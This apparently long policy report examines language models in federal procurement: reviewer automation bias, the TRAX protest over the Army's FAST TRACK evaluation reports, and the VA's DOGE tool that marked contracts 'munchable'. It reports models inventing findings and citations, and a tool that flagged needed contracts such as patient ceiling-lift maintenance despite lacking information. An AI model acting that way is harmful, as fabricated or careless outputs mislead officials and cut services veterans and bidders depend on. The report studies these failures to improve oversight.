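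Other models can also supply warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, showing the average rating from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. But people may relax when there is no warning. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld uncertain advice from clinicians. Withholding it reduced the overall harm from wrong advice, but the clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. A board should use such lights to decide which findings to check first, and still check the green ones.

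The last arrangement is the only one of the four that measures what share of errors an office's reviewers catch. Someone adds false findings to a model's list, deletes some true ones, and counts how many of the changes the reviewers notice. This also keeps them alert, because they know the list contains errors. It is safest to use old proposals. The test needs to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent.

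### How many false findings survive

Suppose a model drafts 200 findings, each with a 2 per cent chance of being unsupported, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the unsupported ones. On average, the draft contains four unsupported findings, and reviewers miss 0.8 of them. The chance that a particular finding is unsupported and missed is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. If the errors are independent, the chance that reviewers miss at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent.

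| Share of false findings caught | False findings left, on average | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 4% |

The first row uses the rate at which Beck's online workers caught errors that they had to understand the rules to spot. To get the chance of a surviving error below 5 per cent, reviewers would have to catch almost 99 per cent of errors. Real errors may also cluster. If the software fails to read one annex, it could produce a dozen false findings about the same company. More reports would then be free of errors than the table suggests, but those with errors would contain more of them.

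Most errors that reviewers miss will not change who wins. Evaluators make mistakes too. If they wrote the findings by hand, got 1 per cent of them wrong and nobody checked their work, at least one error would remain 87 per cent of the time. A model with careful reviewers could do better.

As with requirements packages, careful review uses up much of the time saved in drafting. Suppose an evaluator who has read the proposals takes 15 minutes to write a finding by hand, or 50 hours for 200 findings. The model drafts them in minutes, but comparing each one with the cited page and the RFP takes six minutes, or 20 hours for all 200. If a second person repeats the check, the saving falls from about 30 hours to 10. If she catches half of what the first reader missed, the chance that any error survives falls from 55 to 33 per cent. Spending only one minute on each finding would save nearly 47 hours,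 but reviewers would catch far fewer errors. These times are invented, and each office would need to measure its own.

Hospitals use models to draft replies to patients' messages, so medicine has data on whether editing a draft saves time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 online conversations, that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it. Many felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

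A better model makes fewer errors, but it may also make reviewers less watchful. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as errors become rarer, organisations have to pay people more to keep looking for them. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of unsupported findings from 2 to 0.5 per cent. If reviewers still caught 80 per cent of them, the chance of at least one getting past review would fall from 55 to 18 per cent. If reviewers grew complacent and caught only 40 per cent, it would fall only to 45 per cent.

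### Junior staff who no longer write evaluations

The Army wants evaluation software partly because some of its evaluators are inexperienced, and inexperienced people seem most likely to accept a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop may be larger than it would be with a real tool.

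Evaluators gain much of their experience by writing findings. To write a weakness, a junior evaluator has to find the requirement, search the proposal, decide whether the gap makes failure more likely, and defend her view to the board. If she only approves drafts, she gets much less practice at the first three. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes a similar tension between improving trainees' immediate diagnoses with a model and having them come up with fewer ideas of their own.

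These studies do not follow people over a career or look at contracting staff, so the size of the skill loss is uncertain. Losing some skills, such as formatting an evaluation report by hand, would not matter. More serious losses could take years to appear, because senior evaluators who learned the work without AI can still check a model's drafts. An office may not notice that it has stopped training their successors until those evaluators leave, and the recent cuts to the civilian workforce could make them leave sooner.

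An office can protect the skill by having junior evaluators write some findings unaided and then compare them with the model's. On a live purchase, they should do this for a whole evaluation factor across all the bids, because evaluating Alder unaided and Birch with the model's help would treat the two companies unequally. Junior evaluators can also practice on old proposals with planted errors, and a senior colleague can go through what they missed. An office could require several of these exercises before a junior evaluator checks a model's findings on a live purchase.

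## Answering a bid protest: the record of AI use and the TRAX case

A losing bidder can ask GAO or the Court of Federal Claims to examine the award, however carefully the evaluation board reviewed a model's findings. Many companies go to GAO first because a prompt protest there normally suspends work on the contract until GAO decides. The court can order a remedy, while GAO can only recommend one, though agencies nearly always accept its recommendations. A company that loses at GAO may still sue, as TRAX did over the White Sands contract.

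### What GAO and the court examine

Neither body evaluates the bids again. GAO asks whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation's criteria and procurement law. A company that merely disagrees with the agency's judgement will lose. If it complains of unequal treatment, it must show that the agency denied it a strength for a feature at least "nearly identical" to one in the winning bid.

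The court applies a similar test. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a judge can set aside an award that is arbitrary or unlawful. Witnesses rarely testify. The judge finds the facts from the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Noblis Msd, LLC v. United States* describes this procedure as an "expedited trial on the record".

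The agency assembles this record, and the court presumes that it is complete. A company that thinks something is missing must offer "clear evidence", according to an opinion, reproduced by OrangeSlices AI, in a case brought by CAN Softtech. That standard is hard to meet for a bidder that suspects the board used AI, because it needs evidence about a file it has never seen.

A protester that proves an error must also show competitive prejudice, meaning that without the error it would have had what GAO calls a "substantial chance of receiving the award". This requirement keeps small errors from overturning awards, but it also means that the same error can overturn one award and not another.

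Suppose the Army chooses Birch for the generator contract, and Alder learns from its debriefing that the board marked down Alder's proposal because six mechanics still had to be hired. Alder can prove the error by pointing to page 31 of the proposal. If the selection authority wrote that she paid $1.4 million more to avoid a shortage of mechanics, Alder can probably show prejudice too. If she wrote that she paid for Birch's fault sensors, and mentioned the mechanics only in a list of the board's findings, Alder would probably lose. Much the same thing happened to TRAX at GAO.

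### The White Sands competition

The Army issued its RFP on May 23, 2025, for engineering support to the test centre at White Sands, where the military tries out missiles, drones, sensors and other equipment. The contract pays the winner's costs plus a fixed fee and could run for more than five years. Three companies bid, including Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that was already doing the work.

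The RFP gave quality much more weight than price. Mission capability was the most important factor, and within it management and staffing counted for significantly more than continuity of operations, which covered the handover from the old contract. GAO gives the results for the two leading bids.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: one significant strength, two strengths | Outstanding: two significant strengths, four strengths |
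| Continuity of operations | Good: two strengths, one weakness | Outstanding: three significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The Army announced the $445.9 million award to Southwest Range in February 2026, according to HigherGov. TRAX protested to GAO and challenged, among other things, the single weakness in its evaluation. The board had faulted TRAX for planning to reorganise the existing workforce by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that its workforce plan did not involve it. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake.

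### Why GAO called the error harmless

GAO denied the protest on May 14, 2026. The selection authority had mentioned the weakness when he listed the findings for both companies, but he discussed only Southwest Range's strengths when he explained why it was better. The weakness also fell under the less important part of mission capability. GAO concluded that he had not relied on the weakness and that TRAX therefore had not suffered competitive prejudice.

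Without the weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, and each company would have had four ordinary strengths. But TRAX's rating for continuity of operations might have risen from good to outstanding, which would have given the two companies identical ratings on everything. The Army would then have had to justify paying $29.4 million more on the basis of the written findings alone. TRAX argued in its lawsuit that, given the large premium, there was a reasonable possibility that removing the weakness could have changed the decision, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026).

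GAO assumes that the decision document describes what influenced the official. That is generous, since an official can read about a weakness, think slightly less of the bid and never mention it. But treating every error on a list of findings as prejudicial would be worse, because few large awards would survive a protest. GAO's conclusion was reasonable given how far apart the companies were on significant strengths.

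TRAX's other arguments also failed. It said that companies related to one of Southwest Range's owners made equipment that Southwest Range might have to test. A second contracting officer had investigated this, taken sworn statements and checked them with staff at the range, and GAO found no clear evidence that her investigation was unreasonable. TRAX also challenged a significant strength that Southwest Range had received for promising to keep the entire current workforce, citing a figure of 97 per cent in Southwest Range's proposal. GAO found that this figure was the share of workers the company had retained when its earlier contract began in December 2019.

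### How the AI reports entered the record

TRAX had raised the issue of AI, but GAO's decision did not discuss it. TRAX took the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims (No. 26-796). Federal News Network reported that TRAX's complaint attributed the false weakness to an AI hallucination. TRAX also argued that the selection authority had simply adopted the board's findings, including strengths for Southwest Range that an AI tool might have written, according to the same report.

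The Army's use of AI came out in stages, according to the fullest account of the court's opinion, an article in National Law Review. The Army had asked an analyst to test whether FAST TRACK, its in-house tool for drafting evaluation findings, would be useful in future source selections. The analyst ran all three White Sands proposals through it while the purchase was still under way. The government first told the court that the board had looked at only one of the resulting reports and had found it "not useable". Later declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury, showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

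The government argued that the reports did not belong in the administrative record because nobody had used them to make the decision. The court disagreed, in an opinion it released publicly on September 22, 2026. A document belongs in the record if officials considered it, meaning they had it in front of them while deciding, even if it did not influence their decision. The court wrote that whether the board had found the output reliable "has no bearing on whether it was considered".

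The court gave three reasons for including the reports in the record. First, the reports assessed the actual bids, so they were relevant to choosing between those bids. Second, they were probably produced before the board finished its work, although the government said they came afterwards. Third, officials had received them. The whole board had met to look at one report, and the court found that sending the other two to the contracting officer and two board members was enough to count as consideration.

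This rule covers more than a contracting office might expect. If an evaluator asks a model for Alder's weaknesses, reads the list and rejects every item, she has still considered the list. To test a tool without adding to the record of a live purchase, an office should use proposals from a finished competition. The "test" at White Sands used live bids and sent the results to people who were judging those bids.

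The ruling does not give protesters every AI-related document or require agencies to preserve every AI analysis, as National Law Review notes. If an agency deletes a tool's output, as Special Operations Command said it would, the court may have little to add to the record beyond what officials remember seeing.

### Whether AI caused the false weakness

The court could compare the AI reports with the board's evaluation because both were in the record. Several of the board's passages about the third bidder, which was not a party to the lawsuit, matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence. There was little overlap for TRAX and Southwest Range. TRAX could not show that any error in the findings it challenged came from AI, and the court rejected its protest.

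| Subject | What TRAX alleged | What the Army conceded or the court found | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness about mirroring | AI invented it and nobody on the board checked | The Army conceded the weakness was false; TRAX did not trace it to AI | Who or what first wrote it |
| The board's use of AI | The Army refused to say whether the board used it | The whole board viewed one FAST TRACK report, and two members received the other two | How much the reports influenced each evaluator |
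| Southwest Range's strengths | A tool may have written them | They overlapped little with the AI report | Whether an evaluator took ideas from it in different words |
| The evaluation of the third bidder | | Passages nearly matched the AI report | Whether anyone checked those passages against the proposal |

The public evidence on the false weakness is mixed. TRAX's suspicion is understandable, because FAST TRACK produced a report on its bid, two board members received that report, and somebody seems to have copied the tool's wording into the board's evaluation of another company. But if an evaluator had pasted in a weakness written by the tool, the AI report on TRAX and the board's findings would probably overlap more.

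The word "mirroring" did appear in TRAX's proposal, but whoever wrote the finding seems to have attached it to the wrong plan. Both people and language models make this kind of mistake, so it doesn't show which of them wrote the finding. TRAX made a similar mistake with the 97 per cent figure in its own protest.

A comparison with FAST TRACK's reports doesn't rule out AI either, because an evaluator could have used a different tool, such as a chatbot on GenAI.mil, or rewritten the model's text in her own words. The most direct evidence would be the draft in which the weakness first appeared, with its author and date. Until someone produces that draft, the claim that AI caused the weakness is unproven, and it looks less likely than it did when TRAX sued.

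The matching passages about the third bidder are better evidence of AI use, but they could also match because both texts quote the same proposal or because the tool worked from the board's draft. The court thought it more likely that the AI report came before the final evaluation, which suggests that the board borrowed from the tool, though a copied finding may still be accurate.

### What it would take to win on AI use

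TRAX had asked the court to give the Army's findings less deference because AI might have produced them. Judges defer to an evaluation because officials with relevant expertise have applied their judgement to the bids. If a model wrote the findings and an official only approved them, there may be no judgement to defer to. But similar wording alone can't show whether an official exercised judgement, because boards have always borrowed words from advisers and from one another, and an official can adopt a sentence after thinking hard about it.

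The court accepted that there were similarities but said that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance, according to another article in National Law Review. TRAX had neither connected AI to an error nor explained why relying on it undermined the findings. That is a tougher standard for protesters than the lawyer Ira Rushing had predicted in August, when he said agencies would have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the output. But the copied text concerned a bidder that was not in court, so the judge did not have to decide what would happen if the description of the winner's strengths had come word for word from AI.

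The Court of Federal Claims is a trial court, not an appellate court as the same article says. Its decisions do not bind its other judges or GAO. An appeal would go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, whose rulings do bind the trial court. Other judges may find the reasoning about consideration persuasive, but contracting offices should not treat it as settled law for every protest.

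A bidder may do better by challenging a missing explanation than by trying to prove that AI wrote one. This approach worked in *Eleit Technology*, the January 2026 case mentioned earlier, in which the court blocked a poorly explained Army order that had gone to a competitor, LogiCore. According to Perry, Eleit argued that the Army had failed to document the analysis its best-value terms required. Eleit did not have to show why the explanation was missing. The order was almost certainly the one described in *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract* (Setty, 2026). The court in that case found a "substantial chance" that the protester would have won under a proper evaluation.

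Notice & Comment raises a similar concern about AI. In its hypothetical case, a selection authority who is short of staff and time has an AI assistant rate the proposals, draft the narratives and recommend a winner. She reads the fifty-page report, sees no obvious errors and adopts it. In court, the agency could show what the tool produced but might not be able to show why the output reflected reasoned judgement.

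Such a record could still be hard to challenge. The Army lost *Eleit* because it had written too little, and a language model can fill any gap in an evaluation with plausible prose. A board that used one might produce a longer and tidier explanation than a board that had thought about the bids for weeks. The judge would see no obvious gap, and the protester would have to find a false statement, a criterion that was not in the RFP, or a bid that the board had treated differently.

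### What lawyers tell the court

The government's changing account of the White Sands reports has led to a separate inquiry. The second National Law Review article reports that on October 5, 2026, the court issued an order seeking more information about the government's declarations. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions over factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals.

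An order of this kind lets the attorneys answer before the judge decides whether to penalise them. It does not establish that anyone lied. Attorneys who defend an award depend on the contracting office for the facts, and the file it sends them may not mention an analyst's experiment. But the contracting officer had received AI reports, so the office could have discovered that the first account was incomplete by asking its own people. Asking only the selection authority would have missed the White Sands reports, so before an attorney tells a court that a board did not use AI, someone should ask everyone who handled the proposals which tools they used and what output they received.

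Protesters have also had trouble with AI. In October 2026, GAO admonished a company for inaccurate case citations, apparently produced with AI, in a protest over the Navy's evaluation of its $166 million proposal for information technology services, according to Setty (2026). By February, PubKGroup had carried a headline about GAO rebuking a protester for hallucinated citations. These mistakes are easier to catch than a false finding about a bid because anyone can look up a legal decision, but only a few people may compare an evaluation with the proposals. They can still damage a protester's credibility, particularly if it is accusing the agency of failing to check AI output.

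### Whether protests are enough oversight

One could argue that the government needs no special oversight of AI in source selection because losing bidders already provide it. They have a strong financial reason to look for mistakes, and they know their own proposals better than any auditor would. Their outside lawyers can often see the evaluation and rival bids under a protective order, which bars them from sharing the contents with their clients. TRAX's lawsuit partly supports this argument. It revealed AI reports that the Army had left out of the record and led to a correction of the government's account of who had seen them.

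But TRAX had two advantages that many bidders would lack. The contract it lost was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it could justify paying for both a GAO protest and a lawsuit. It could also point to a false finding about its own proposal, which gave it a reason to suspect that AI had been used.

Salient CRGT had much less success with its claim that a Defense Department agency had let AI evaluate bids. Defense One says that GAO dismissed the allegation in January 2026, while Burr & Forman says that the company abandoned it. Both may be right, because GAO commonly dismisses arguments that protesters stop pursuing. Either way, GAO did not decide whether the agency had used AI properly.

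Defense One reports that the Defense Department has acknowledged some use of AI in judging bids on recent solicitations. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, expects more protests but warns that they are harder to prove when the use of AI is undisclosed. Since the court's opinion in TRAX, bidders have had better questions to ask at a debriefing. National Law Review suggests asking whether anyone generated AI reports on particular proposals, when, and who received them. An agency asked only whether it used AI may answer about the final decision, but a question about who received reports would have covered the White Sands test. The agency may still answer vaguely, but a specific answer that later proves false could help the bidder persuade a judge that the record is incomplete.

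Some evidence becomes available only after a company has protested. If a model credits Birch with a night crew that Birch never promised, Alder's lawyers might find the error once they can read Birch's proposal, but Alder needs another reason to file the protest.

The third bidder at White Sands had the best evidence that a board had copied from an AI report, but that evidence appeared in a lawsuit brought by another company. The court's public opinion came out about seven months after the award, and GAO generally gives a bidder ten days to protest once it knows, or should know, the grounds. The third bidder could sue, but it would have to show that it had a substantial chance of beating both TRAX and Southwest Range, and the copied passages might well be true.

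Protests might correct only a few of the errors that models make. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 awards each contain one false finding by a model. In 50 of them, the finding criticises a losing bidder, which can check it against its own proposal. If one in five of those bidders protests, there will be ten protests. If the error affected the decision in three of the ten, GAO would recommend a remedy, or the court would order one, in three of the 100 cases. Agencies sometimes reconsider an award voluntarily after a protest, which would raise that number. In many of the other cases, the right company would have won anyway. Protests also deter carelessness, because contracting officers don't know in advance which awards bidders will challenge.

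The rule on prejudice limits what protests can do about a faulty tool. *Judge Rejects Protest Over $152M Military Scrap Sale* (Setty, December 2, 2026) reported that the Court of Federal Claims had found the Defense Logistics Agency's evaluation irrational but denied the protest because the company had not shown that the error harmed its chances. This rule is a sensible way to decide who should hold a contract but a poor way to find out whether software works, since a tool can make the same mistake in ten competitions before it affects who wins one.

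GAO found the false weakness in the White Sands evaluation harmless, so it did not need to establish how the weakness arose. TRAX complained that the Army never explained it. If an evaluator misread the proposal, the Army may need to train its evaluators better. If an AI tool produced the finding, the Army needs to know before another board uses the tool on a closer competition.

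## Reviewing contracts after they are signed

The generator contract would run for years after any protest ended. People now use, or propose using, language models to track what such a contract requires, check its invoices and decide whether the government still needs it.

### Terms, invoices and duplicates

A model can read a contract and fill in a table of deadlines, quantities and prices, but superseded text can cause errors here too. If a later modification cut the number of generators from 40 to 36, a model that sees only the original contract will report 40 and cite the page where that number appears, so the file has to include every modification, in order.

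Dollar amounts are harder to extract because a contract contains several correct figures. Suppose Birch's $21.4 million covers one year and four optional years, at the same price each year. The Army then commits only $4.28 million at the start. If it ends the contract after two years, it saves at most $12.84 million, before any settlement with Birch. A tool asked for the "contract value" could return any of these three amounts.

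Software checks an invoice by comparing what the company billed with what the contract allows and what the inspection reports show. A model is useful for reading reports mechanics wrote in their own words, while ordinary code can do the arithmetic. If Birch bills for 36 inspections and the file holds 30 reports, someone needs to ask about the other six. Such a check could catch some costly failures. Briseño (*VA Paid $11.2M For Suicide Prevention Services It Never Got*, 2026) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for a backup suicide prevention line for a year without receiving it.

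Some of this review needs no language model. *Review of Open Obligations in VBA's General Operating Expenses Account* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, found about 2,200 stale undelivered orders worth $1.9 billion. Staff had not consistently done the monthly reviews that policy requires. A database query can list every order with no recent activity, but someone has to find out whether the government still needs each one.

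Models can also search for duplicate contracts by comparing descriptions, but contracts with similar descriptions may cover different work. A base might have one contract for standby generators and another for mobile ones, with nearly identical work statements but no equipment in common. The reviewer should compare the equipment lists and locations before calling either contract redundant. A search for contracts to renegotiate can mislead in a similar way, because a part that looks overpriced may come with faster delivery.

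The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees many defence contracts after award, wants to use more AI. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 would move it from traditional product checks to predictive, risk-based monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov. *Tech Directorate hosts Innovation Day* (Szoke, 2026) describes an event where the agency promoted AI and data-driven decisions to more than 2,800 staff. These statements of direction don't show how well any tool works.

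Risk-based monitoring, which sends inspectors where software predicts trouble, makes sense when inspectors are scarce. But a factory that nobody visits has few recorded defects, so the software may keep rating it as safe. The agency could guard against this by inspecting some factories at random and checking whether those rated low-risk really have fewer defects.

### The tool that marked veterans' contracts for cancellation

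The best-documented use of a language model to choose contracts to cut was at the VA, a civilian department that runs hospitals for former service members and pays them benefits. In June 2025, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published an account based on the tool's code, the list of contracts it flagged, and an interview with the programmer who wrote it.

Sahil Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. He was an experienced software engineer with no background in government or health care. A presidential order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia said the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 90,000. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of his code the next day, using AI to help write it. He used "munchable" to mean a contract that the VA could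 do without.

The program ran a model twice on each contract. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and the second classified the contract as "munchable" or not. Both passes covered only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, according to ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts. The opening pages of a contract usually contain only summary information. Newer OpenAI models could process more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

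The first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the list by value would have shown the repeated figure. In some cases the model had used an outdated version of the contract, and in others it had picked an irrelevant number. The correct values were already in public databases, so the program didn't need to use a model to find them. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

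The second pass relied on instructions that experts in AI and procurement told ProPublica were badly defined.

| What the model had to judge | What it lacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the work was direct patient care | Knowledge of what doctors and nurses depend on | It flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Whether VA staff could do the work themselves | Information about staffing and skills | It flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason, during a hiring freeze |
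| Whether the work was a "soft service" | A clear rule on which services to keep | It flagged many audit and compliance contracts |
| Whether it concerned diversity programmes | A definition, and the pages likely to mention them | It flagged very few |
| Whether the price was reasonable | Normal government prices and the rest of the contract | It had no sound basis for an answer |

One contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model entered "not found" in every field, then labeled the contract "munchable". Its stated reasons were that there was no evidence of direct clinical support and that the work was probably administrative. The program treated missing information as a reason to cancel the contract, when a safer design would have sent it to a person for review.

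The prompt's history may help explain that. ProPublica found that the only clarifications added in response to past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If developers correct a tool only when it flags too few contracts, it will flag more and more contracts that the department needs.

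The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. The cancelled contracts included one for maintaining a gene sequencing device for cancer research and one for analyzing blood samples for another research project. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because the VA was already cutting contracts before Lavingia arrived.

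### How officials answered

Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made" and that he would never recommend following his code's output blindly. He said he had given the list to VA employees and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times. VA officials would not say whether they would keep using the tool.

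Conditions for human review were already poor before the tool existed. On February 21, 2025, the VA told officials to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). Four days later, senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered terminations before some reviews were finished. ProPublica found that one email gave staff no more than 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, which may be too few to explain why a hospital needs it, even for someone who has read a model's output carefully.

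Government Executive (2025) reported that two senators had asked the VA's inspector general to look into the cancellations and the use of AI. The review that followed in September 2026 examined 2,210 contract actions. The VA never terminated 1,675 of them. It terminated the other 535 and later reinstated 100 of those, almost one in five. The inspector general also found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules, which suggests that following the rules did not prevent many decisions the department later reversed.

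The VA told Congress in May 2025 that its terminated contracts were worth $120.9 billion. The 435 that stayed terminated were worth about $1.1 billion over their full terms, including money the VA had already paid. One contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. These errors resemble the tool's, but officials blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values and employees who did not understand contracting terms. Military Times reports no finding that AI caused them.

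People can easily blame AI for a bad cancellation without evidence. At a 2025 hearing, a contractor described losing work on the VA's electronic health records, and Representative Mark Takano guessed that an algorithm had matched keywords and wrongly classified the contract as a duplicate (Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025)). But the tool's instructions, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, were to spare record systems that directly supported patient care. The model may not have followed that instruction, or people may have cancelled the contract without the model.

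### What the Defense Department can learn from it

Current models would avoid some of the tool's faults because they can read a whole contract and would misread fewer values. They still can't find information that is not in the file, and defence contracts often leave out why the work matters. If an Army tool had instructions to spare only "direct support to combat", it might flag generator maintenance as a routine building service. The unit's own plans, some of which could be classified, might be the only record that the generators power a radar.

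Even an accurate tool would flag many contracts that a command needs, because most contracts are necessary. Suppose a command has 10,000 contracts and could do without 500. A tool that flags 90 per cent of the unnecessary contracts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would list 450 unnecessary contracts and 950 necessary ones. About two-thirds of the list would be contracts the command should keep. If checking each one with the unit took an hour, checking the whole list would take 1,400 hours. A command that allowed a single day for the review would in effect be cutting contracts based on the tool's output alone.

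Officials also need to know how much a cancellation saves. The Department of Homeland Security claimed that its 2025 terminations could avoid more than $10.5 billion in costs. GAO found that about 95 per cent of this came from ending information technology contracts whose requirements the department was still buying elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*. By March 2026, the terminated contracts had freed $92.4 million, net of settlements and continuing work. A model that adds up the face value of flagged contracts would overstate savings in the same way.

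The Defense Department has had similar trouble, apparently without AI being involved. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered terminations that he said covered $5.1 billion in spending and would save nearly $4 billion. Four days later DOGE listed a military health contract among its savings, but GAO found that nobody had terminated it, according to Defense News (2026). Before officials announce a saving, someone should confirm that the contracting officer has signed the termination.

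### Altered documents in a payment dispute

A reviewer who reads the whole contract file can still reach the wrong conclusion if documents in it are false. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between contractors and civilian agencies, found that someone at the construction company Venergy had altered financial statements. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that Venergy was appealing the Department of Veterans Affairs' termination of its contract and seeking about $4.23 million for delays, while the department sought about $1.84 million because the company had missed its deadline.

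In a required exchange of evidence, Venergy handed over audited financial statements. Someone had put white boxes over the statements' schedules of contracts and earnings and had changed figures and commentary, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (2026). The board found that the changes would have inflated one overhead claim by more than $1.1 million and another by more than $100,000.

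The evidence that AI was involved is weak. Venergy's chief executive testified that neither he nor the company's outside accountant had altered the records. He said a former employee who promoted the use of Grok had access to his PDF editing account, but he did not know whether that person had made the changes. The company had not asked the former employee or opened an investigation. Anyone can use ordinary PDF software to place a white box over a page. As a penalty, the board dismissed the $4.23 million claim, but it let the dispute over the termination and the VA's own claim continue.

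For reviewers, how the VA caught the changes matters more than what software was used to make them. Its damages expert could not reconcile the statements with information the department already had. A model that read only the altered statements would probably have extracted the false totals accurately and cited the right pages. Checking the totals against Venergy's invoices might not have helped, because a company that falsifies one record can falsify the others to match.

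Defence auditors have the same problem when they test a contractor's costs against its own books. A reviewer should compare at least some claims with records the contractor does not control. For the generators, the reviewer could check the base's gate log to see whether a mechanic arrived, and the running-hours meter on each engine to see whether the annual test took place. An auditor can also get financial statements directly from the accounting firm that audited them. When one document turns out to be false, the reviewer should recheck the others, because the board said falsified evidence casts doubt on everything the party produced.

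A false reference to a document in the file is as easy to check as an invented case citation in a bid protest. In *Huffman Construction LLC* (2025), the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears defence contract disputes, looked up a field service report cited by the contractor's lawyers and found a letter that did not mention any such report. Altered records are harder to catch. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Washington Technology that catching AI-driven fraud now depends on whistleblowers or on fakes bad enough for a person to notice.

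### Who notices a mistake after award

Before award, several companies have a reason to look for errors in an evaluation. After award, the contractor is usually the only outsider with a similar reason to look for errors, and it will complain only about those that cost it money. If a model approves an invoice for six generator inspections that never happened, Birch has no reason to object, and Alder never sees the invoice. Auditors may find the overpayment later, but an uninspected generator may fail before they do.

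A contractor that loses its contract will object, but it has less to argue about than a losing bidder. The government can end a contract for its own convenience even if the company has done nothing wrong. The contractor can then claim certain costs, but it generally can't recover the profit it expected on the cancelled work. In an April 2026 case described in Mondaq's *Olé Olé Olé Olé*, a Zambian radio station recovered severance costs after an American agency ended its contract. The board denied the station's claim for broadcasting slots it had bought beyond the 30-day notice period. The board could decide both claims without judging whether ending the contract was wise.

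In payment disputes, one official is clearly responsible. In July 2026 the armed services board ruled that only an authorised contracting officer can issue the final decision that starts a contractor's 90 days to appeal, according to National Law Review's *A Pay Estimate Isn't a Final Decision*. A signature from the government's on-site representative does not count. A model's finding that the Army owes Birch nothing therefore does not start the appeal period until a contracting officer adopts it in a final decision.

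Contractors may also not know that software flagged their contracts. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the VA had not disclosed AI's prominent role in identifying contracts to cut. Lavingia posted his code online in late March 2025, and some contractors wrote to ask him how to avoid cancellation or why it had happened. They could find the criteria in the code, but not the model's output for their own contracts.

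A cancellation can also take effect before anyone checks it. On February 25, 2025, the VA's secretary announced nearly $2 billion in contract cuts. Within two hours, the department's acting health chief had identified more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, and a contracting official then ordered a halt, according to The Spokesman-Review. The objection worked because a senior doctor knew what the contracts did and could reach the people in charge. The inspector general's public review came about nineteen months later.

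That day, the VA also terminated a contract for auditing invoices from companies that examine veterans for disability claims, then reinstated it about six months later. Lavingia wrote his tool after that termination, and it flagged other audit contracts as soft services. An office that cuts audits may reduce its spending but lose its best way to find overpayments.

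## A procedure for controlled use

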